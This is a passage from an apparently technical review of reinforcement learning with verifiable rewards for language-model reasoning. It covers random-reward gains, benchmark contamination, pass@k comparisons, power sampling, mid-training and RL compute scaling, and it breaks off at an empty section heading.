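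The model consistently became more certain of its outputs with clipping and less certain without it, but accuracy could rise in either case. Greater confidence is therefore neither a sufficient nor a necessary explanation for the improvement.

### Low starting scores and memorized answers

Part of the 21.4-point gain may just make up for a bad prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. The irrelevant text couldn't have taught the model mathematics, so the default prompt was probably lowering its score.

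Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with the chat template, the fixed wrapper that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Base models are not trained with this template, and adding it sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Training with rewards mostly restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without the template. Recovering this lost accuracy accounts for much of the apparent gain, but does not explain why random rewards would teach the format to Qwen and not to Llama.

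"Reasoning or Memorization?" attributes the improvement to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen test problems during pre-training. In its experiment, each model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right final answer to 53.6%, without having seen the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems. Qwen had evidently seen much of MATH-500 during pre-training, so training could raise its score by making it recall answers more often.

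To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, each with either 5 or 10 steps. The answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so they gave partial credit for an answer *a* close to the true value *b*:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99 to a problem whose true value is 100 would receive a reward of 0.495. With these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best result from 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Reversed rewards, which were higher for wrong answers, quickly destroyed the model's performance.

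Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical strength. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. The model may have no better approach to long decimal arithmetic for training to bring out. A test on new problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500 would better separate the two explanations.

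Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. As training with wrong-answer rewards continued, the correct answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even though the text as a whole became less so. In Llama and OLMo, the answers and the text both became less predictable. One would expect the Qwen result if training had made stored answers easier to retrieve while slightly damaging the model's general grasp of text.

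They also copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement carried over. Much of it carried over from layers 18 to 20, but very little from layer 21. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this part of the network.

These results are stronger evidence of where the improvement arises than of memory being its cause. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but learning to finish its answers would produce the same change. The score also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which they treat as uncontaminated. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting, so even on their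 account, recall isn't the only cause.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that the model's strength determines how it responds. They calculate how much of the advantage that right attempts should receive goes astray when the rewards are random. For a group of *G* attempts of which *n* are right, the expected loss is:

$$E[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less and its training is less erratic.

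This explains why random rewards might do less harm to a strong model, but not why they would help it, since their expected push on right attempts is zero at any level of accuracy. The loss is small for a strong model because correct rewards would have added little. The loss is also 1.75 when only two of the sixteen attempts are right, so the formula alone doesn't favour strong models over weak ones.

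The experiments are more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave random rewards to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason from R1's solutions. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed as the updates grew out of control. With clipping, its gains were similar to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may well have the same contamination, did not make similar gains. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement, but the Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early on.

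The distilled Llama shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen's own models. It is weaker evidence against contamination, since Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. A model that imitates R1 also writes long answers, and some of the gain may have come from finishing them within the 8,192-token limit.

### Identical attempts, different results

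Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the attempts' quality from the effect of the model that learns from them. They used two checkpoints, or saved stages, of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in mid-training, after the model had read another 5 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused text. On newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K, the checkpoints scored 2.5% and 13.5%, respectively.

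Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint generate a fixed set of attempts and assigned the rewards by coin toss. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, keeping each attempt's reward the same for both checkpoints. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of checkpoint and set.

| Who wrote the attempts | Who learned from them | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
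| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average from training on its own attempts, while the older checkpoint gained 2.9 from the same attempts. Both had the same number of wrong attempts rewarded by luck, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain the difference, and something about the learner must matter. The quality of the attempts seems to matter too, since both checkpoints gained more from the better set.

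The runs behind these averages varied widely. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses information about correctness that the rewards never contained, so the means are a fairer measure of what random rewards can do.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues started from a later mid-training checkpoint that scored 20.5% and replaced each training question with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a math problem, show its reasoning and mark its final answer, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned to solve particular problems from meaningless questions, but it could have practised working in steps and giving an answer in the expected form.

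They also compared correct and random rewards across the model's development, and describe three stages:

- **Dormant.** After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither reward helped. The mean gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- **Receptive.** At the end of pre-training, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones added 4.3.
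- **Autodidactic (self-taught).** Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

The last stage is less distinct than its name suggests. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three. The stages came in a broadly similar order on programming and on questions about invented facts, though the timing differed. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, never reached the last stage.

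OLMo couldn't have memorized the answers to these test problems because they were new, yet random rewards sometimes raised its accuracy several times over. This suggests that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains. Familiarity could still play a part, since mid-training may have taught the model what such problems usually look like and how people set out their solutions. Learning these patterns is different from recalling an answer, and developers would want a model to learn them. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial and that, for example, the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already work out.

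### How much did correct rewards add?

The difference between the gains from correct and random rewards estimates how much information about correctness contributes. The table lists mean or reported gains from this section, with Rad and colleagues' Python result for comparison.

| Model and test | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | +29.1 | +21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | +15.3 | +10.2 |
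| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, new arithmetic problems | steady gains | no reliable gain |
| OLMo-2-7B after pre-training, new word problems | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | +8.0 | +0.6 |

Only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained on MATH-500 depended on the rewards being correct, so such gains are poor evidence that a model has learned from whether its answers were right. On new problems, correct rewards were far more dependable than random ones. All four OLMo runs with correct rewards at the end of pre-training finished above 60%, while random rewards at that stage did very little.

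These experiments also give little reason to doubt R1-Zero's results, because in none of them did random rewards produce a gain comparable to R1-Zero's on AIME 2024. But without a matching run on random rewards, it is unknown how much of R1-Zero's gain required the answer checker.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible. A low starting score leaves room for easy gains, and habits or memorized answers from pre-training can produce those gains. Clipping may make these habits and answers more common in some runs, but it is the least certain of the explanations because the results conflict.

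### Controls for a sound experiment

A study that credits a new reward with better reasoning needs a second run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings. A run that rewards only the answer's format also helps by showing how much the model gained from learning to format its answers. The study can credit the new reward only with improvement beyond these baselines.

The starting score also needs checking. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results for the same models, and *Spurious Rewards* is first on their list of discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version prompted with a few worked examples or a request to reason step by step, because such prompting requires no training.

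Results from one model family may not hold for others. Shao and colleagues retested TTRL and a method that trains on a single problem, and found that both helped Qwen models but often did nothing for other models. Zuo and colleagues did see a gain from TTRL with Llama-3.1-8B, so the outcome may depend on settings as well as the model. Testing a reward on several families, with more than one configuration for each, would show whether it works generally.

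The test problems should be newer than the model or freshly generated. But new competitions have few problems, and generated problems tend to cover a narrow skill. A study that uses both can check whether the results agree.

Finally, researchers should train with many random seeds and report the mean and the spread, not the best run. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account on Interconnects by a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, reports a gain of 15.8 points from random rewards, while the paper reports 21.4. The OLMo runs varied far more. At the checkpoint where random rewards worked best, four of the eight runs gained at least 45 points and the other four gained almost nothing on average, so a team that trained only once could have reported either result.

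## Does the signal create new ability or bring out what the model already has?

Correct rewards improved OLMo-2-7B on new word problems far more than random rewards did, so the model must have learned something from the answer checker. It may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only have become reliable at producing solutions it already found occasionally. Researchers distinguish these possibilities by giving the original model many attempts at each problem and checking whether it then solves as many as the trained model.

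### One attempt or 256

If a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or about 92%. Suppose that, on a test of 100 such problems, training raises the chance per attempt to 50% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
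| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The trained model is forty times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but after about 160 attempts each, the base model has solved more of the problems. This reversal suggests that training made the model produce some existing solutions more often and lose others. If the trained model stayed ahead no matter how many attempts both had, that would suggest new ability.

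Repeated attempts can't fully settle whether a model can already solve a problem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts even a bad model would solve everything. With a limited number, a model that has a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so 256 failures don't prove that it can't solve the problem.

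### Curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reward-trained models with the models they started from. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Both models in each pair had the same prompt and 16,384-token limit.

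The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

Results on individual problems are similar. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

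Yue and colleagues tested whether the choice of algorithm mattered by training Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The table shows results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
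| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |

The algorithms performed similarly. Even with the best one, the trained model's pass@1 on Omni-MATH was 41 points below the base model's pass@256, which Yue and colleagues treat as the upper limit of what training could achieve.

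The table also weakens the paper's claim that base models outperform trained models on every benchmark. On MATH-500, all six trained models solved slightly more problems in 256 attempts than the base model, and on Omni-MATH three of them matched or slightly beat it. A clear loss appeared only with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems, so the extra training mainly improved performance on problems the model had already practised.

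### Could the base model be guessing?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model may therefore get credit at large *k* for problems it can't solve.

Guessing could also favour the base model over the trained one, because the base model's answers vary more. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counted the different final answers in 16 attempts at AIME problems. Qwen3-4B-Base gave 9.4 on average and its reward-trained version gave 8.0, so the base model had more chances to be right by luck.

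Yue and colleagues checked whether models reached correct answers through sound reasoning by reading their work on hard problems, defined as those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model reasoned soundly on five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model on four of six.

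These checks show that the base model can reach some rare correct answers by reasoning, but the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results are stronger evidence because the curves crossed there too, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

### Better answers without training

If rewards mainly make likely solutions even likelier, a different way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without any training, problem set or answer checker. Their method, power sampling, raises the base model's probability for each complete response *x* to a power and samples in proportion to the result:

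$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)^{\alpha}$$

They found that an *α* of 4 worked best. A response that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature, a standard way to make a model choose likely tokens more often, applies the same power to one token at a time, which can give different results. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has one possible continuation, and the complete response has a probability of 40%. Opening B has three, each giving a response with a probability of 20%. Low temperature applies the power to the openings' total probabilities, 40% and 60%, and picks B 84% of the time. Power sampling applies it to the probabilities of the complete responses and picks A 84% of the time. It therefore tends to avoid openings that are likely only because many individually less likely solutions begin that way.

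Nobody can list every possible response and its probability, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with repeated revision:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The new version *x*′ replaces the old version *x* with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

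where *q* is the probability of proposing one version from the other.

4. After ten such revisions, the model moves on to the next block.

The table shows single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO version had trained on MATH problems.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
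| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling raised the MATH-500 score by 25.2 points, compared with 28.9 for GRPO, and beat GRPO in programming. With many attempts, it kept up with the base model while GRPO fell behind. But lowering the temperature alone added 19.4 points on MATH-500, about two-thirds of GRPO's gain, so much of the apparent effect of rewards on this model could be achieved by changing one setting.

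Karan and Du's power sampling had its largest lead over GRPO, nearly 60 points, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini. That lead is weak evidence of how well sampling works because GRPO training had failed on this model. It had hardly changed the model's MATH-500 score and had lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and later work tries to reduce the computation it needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses a faster sampler that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain.

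### Where sampling falls short

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on 120 harder problems from AIME 2022 to 2025. GRPO had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on these from 10.0% to 19.3%. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. It also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because repeated text is very probable once a loop has begun.

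In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from rewards across three pairs of models. Karan and Du found a larger share, partly because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from a base model already sampled at a low temperature. Measured from a low-temperature baseline, Karan and Du's method still covered 61% of the gap to GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues then generated responses with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME.

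Some of these choices were superficial. The trained model opened every response with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. The later choices mattered more, and most were ordinary changes of wording, with only a few words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" at likely places by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit of such words depended on their timing.

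These results bear on another argument from Yue and colleagues. They measured how predictable the trained model's responses to two AIME problems were to the base model, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own more typical responses. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model. But their measure, perplexity, averages over all tokens, so the few choices that made the difference could easily have little effect on it. If 40 tokens in a 1,000-token response each became ten times less likely, perplexity would rise by only about 10%, while the probability of the whole response would fall by a factor of 10<sup>40</sup>.

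The base model could write 96% of a successful response, which supports the view that it already had most of the ability. But at least on hard problems, its own probabilities weren't enough to identify the right choices at the remaining points. The information needed to identify them came from training with the answer checker.

The mixture also did best with 256 attempts per problem, solving 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates the value of what it learned, because its responses had become too similar. The mixture's lead over the base model could still be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that rewards created reasoning the base model lacked.

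### Can training reach problems the base model never solves?

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR has no effective way to go beyond the base model, because the model produces no correct attempts to reinforce on the problems that most need new reasoning. It proposes to fix this with a curriculum, which means choosing the order of the training problems.

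Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, and this matches its true chance of success. Its pass@256 on that problem is then already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can barely raise that figure, but it can make the model's responses more alike and make it lose rare solutions to other problems.

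Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. They scored each wrong attempt −1. If the group mean were not subtracted, as it is in GRPO, that score would make failed approaches less likely and others more likely, which is presumably how the model could learn from failures alone.

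They also found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but made a larger number unsolvable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%.

Counts like these are hard to interpret without a control. Sampling the same base model twice would also make some problems seem newly solvable and others newly unsolvable, because a problem with a low chance of success may or may not be solved in 256 attempts. The gains and losses are convincing only to the extent that they exceed the changes from resampling alone. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses are mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, which is also where chance matters most.

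Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that training runs have been too short, and that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries. Pass@256 fell in the longer runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which seems to point the other way. But both teams trained repeatedly on one set of mathematics problems, so they didn't test longer training on more varied tasks. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale reinforcement learning could overtake the base model.

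Models may also gain new skills by combining old ones, as Yuan and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper subtitled *LLMs learn new skills in RL by composing old ones*. Suppose, for example, that a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never be enough. If practice on shorter problems makes each step 90% reliable, the chance of solving the long problem in one attempt rises to 12%. Whether this is a new ability depends on whether ability means doing each step, which the model could already do, or solving the whole problem, which in practice it couldn't.

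The answer may depend on model size. *LUMOS* (2026) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters and suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning capability in smaller ones, while at 32 billion its only advantage is finding solutions more efficiently. The evidence is that RLVR's lead over supervised fine-tuning shrinks as models grow, which only indirectly indicates what the base models could already do. The result also fits poorly with the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found at 7 billion parameters. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes what models write but not how they represent arithmetic errors internally. This supports the view that rewards bring out existing ability, but the paper tested only one kind of internal representation.

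### Why reliability matters anyway

A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME tests, Qwen3-4B-Base produced a right answer in at least one of 16 attempts for 30.0% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only 16.7%. The trained model was right 19.3% of the time with a single attempt. It therefore beat a vote over 16 attempts by the base model while generating roughly an eighth as much text, even though its responses were about twice as long.

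If a checker is available when the model is in use, as it often is in programming, many attempts that each take little compute can replace some of this training. Without a checker, making a rare success reliable gives users something they couldn't otherwise get. It also helps further training, because there are fewer groups in which every attempt fails.

### Learning from eight problems

If training mostly brings out existing ability, a few problems might be enough. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLVR on a single example could bring significant gains. One problem can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability that improved. But Shao and colleagues found that training on one example often fails outside the Qwen family.

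*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* looks for the reason. Rahman and colleagues drew eight problems at random from different levels of difficulty, instead of selecting a particularly good example. They left out any problem that the model always or never solved in 16 attempts. They then recorded the saturation step, the first step at which the training reward came within 1% of its highest value. The table shows how many points accuracy had improved by that step.

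| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +18.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +12.7 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +8.8 | +3.9 |

Llama mastered the eight training problems much faster than the Qwen models but improved less on other problems, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as memorization. A group of answers that are all correct produces no update, so a model that memorizes the answers early also stops learning early. For all three models, training on 2,048 problems had given no better results on the mathematics tests by the same step, so the number of problems mattered little until the reward levelled off.

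The comparison between the families isn't entirely fair because the Qwen models were base models, while the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore have come from learning to give answers properly. In support of this, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21.0 points higher on MATH-500 after training on eight graph puzzles that contained no competition mathematics.

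The families also differed when the signal was poor. When the wrong labels were the model's own most common mistakes, Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, while Llama got worse once 50% were wrong. Qwen also got worse at that level on graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training text. The difference between the families therefore probably comes from their pre-training data rather than their design. When rewards were based on a majority vote among the model's own answers, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained on mathematics, made lasting gains.

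Llama's attempts varied more than Qwen's, so lack of variety doesn't explain its weakness. In mathematics, a judging model found that Llama more often reached right answers through steps that didn't support them, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers and was filling in the reasoning.

### Changing the starting model

Rahman and colleagues then tried to fix this before reinforcement learning. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Base and trained one copy on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned both versions on the same 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. They then trained each resulting model by reinforcement learning with each of the three weak signals: eight problems, 70% wrong labels, or majority votes.

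| Extra mathematical text | Fine-tuning | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No | final solutions | no gain or worse |
| No | reasoning traces | modest gains, except with wrong labels |
| Yes | final solutions | modest gains, only with wrong labels |
| Yes | reasoning traces | the largest gains with all three signals |

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces also delayed saturation and made the reasoning fit the answers better. Both kinds of fine-tuning should have taught the model how to present an answer, so formatting doesn't explain the difference. The traces were much longer, at about 1 billion tokens compared with 0.27 billion, but 52 billion tokens of mathematical text without traces helped less. Llama could therefore learn from these poor signals once it had seen how to reason at length. In their survey of training data, Li and colleagues similarly conclude that fine-tuning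 on a few demonstrations brings out strong behaviour only if the skill is already within the base model's reach.

To find out what Llama lacked, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*OctoThinker*, 2025) had earlier given Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B the same GRPO training with correct rewards. Qwen improved steadily and wrote longer solutions. Llama learned to begin with an empty answer box and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It gained little and even got worse on GSM8K.

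The team then tried different kinds of mid-training on Llama, using 20 billion tokens for each, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The quality of the mathematical web pages made a large difference. Reinforcement learning improved Llama substantially after mid-training on the MegaMath-Web-Pro dataset, but only slightly after FineMath-4plus, which led to the same runaway repetition. Adding questions with long worked reasoning helped further but made the reinforcement learning unstable. Questions with short solutions helped only once the mixture included some instruction-following examples.

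The final recipe trained Llama on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion tokens with short solutions, long solutions or both. After reinforcement learning, the resulting models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The reward was the same kind of answer check that had barely improved the original Llama.

The base model's test scores were a poor guide to how much it would improve when trained with rewards. As Wang and colleagues extended mid-training to 100 billion tokens, the base model's scores often changed little, but the model gained more from the reward training that followed.

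## How much of the progress came from compute, data and longer answers instead?

In the experiments with Llama, neither the reward nor the extra mathematical text alone explains the gain. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the models that companies released between 2024 and 2026. Developers changed the learning signal, but they also used far more compute for reinforcement learning, started from better base models, collected new training problems and let their models write longer answers. Comparing an older product with a newer one can't show which of these changes mattered.

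### What developers say they spend

Almost every public figure for the amount of reinforcement learning comes from developers or their suppliers, and outsiders can't check it. DeepSeek's figures imply that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training its base model, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They also cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and its successor o3. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?*

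Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, says RLVR offered so much capability for the money that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". He says the models of 2025 were similar in size to earlier ones but had much longer reinforcement learning runs. If he is right, larger models explain little of that year's progress, though base models can also improve without getting larger.

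Scale AI, which provides training data to several large developers, describes a similar shift. In February 2026, a manager there said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), which reports his comments, gives no breakdown by compute. The figures cover only Scale AI's work, and the company has an interest in demand for its products.

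### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) measuring how accuracy grows with reinforcement learning. Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate reasoning traces. They trained it on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held out from that set. For a fixed model and training set, they describe accuracy *R* after *C* GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve:

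$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting accuracy and *A* is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the recommended recipe, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is 2,542 GPU-hours and *B* is 1.92. The model therefore makes 90% of its total gain in 8,000 GPU-hours, and doubling the compute to 16,000 only brings it to 97%.

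The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. By that curve, though, the model had already made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point, so there was little left to predict. The choice of curve still mattered, because a power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted from the same data that accuracy would eventually reach 100%, but accuracy levelled off near 65%.

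| Run | GPU-hours to half the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Longer limit on answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Larger batch (2,048 attempts instead of 768) | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 71.0% |

Repeated runs suggested an error of about 2 points in the ceiling, so these differences are probably real. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's best performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models also differ in design, so size may not account for all of the ten-point difference.

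Some technical details also changed the ceiling. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different token probabilities. In one early version of the recipe, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer to reduce this mismatch raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's update rule also raised it. Other choices mainly affected speed, including whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation, a step in GRPO that Liu and colleagues had criticized. But when Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the ceiling always stayed within the margin of error, so a technique's effect depended on which others were already in use.

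The study never varied the source of the reward. In every run, an answer checker or unit tests determined whether the reward was +1 or −1, and the study leaves richer rewards and models that act as judges to future work. It shows that the same signal can lead to very different results, but it doesn't show how a different signal would have performed.

It also gives a reason to be cautious about small comparisons of rewards. At about 10,900 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 94% of its gain, while the run with larger batches had made only half of its own. Yet the larger batches led to a higher ceiling. Many experiments that compare learning signals last only a few hundred steps, so their rankings might also change with more training.

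### The same reward with other data and models

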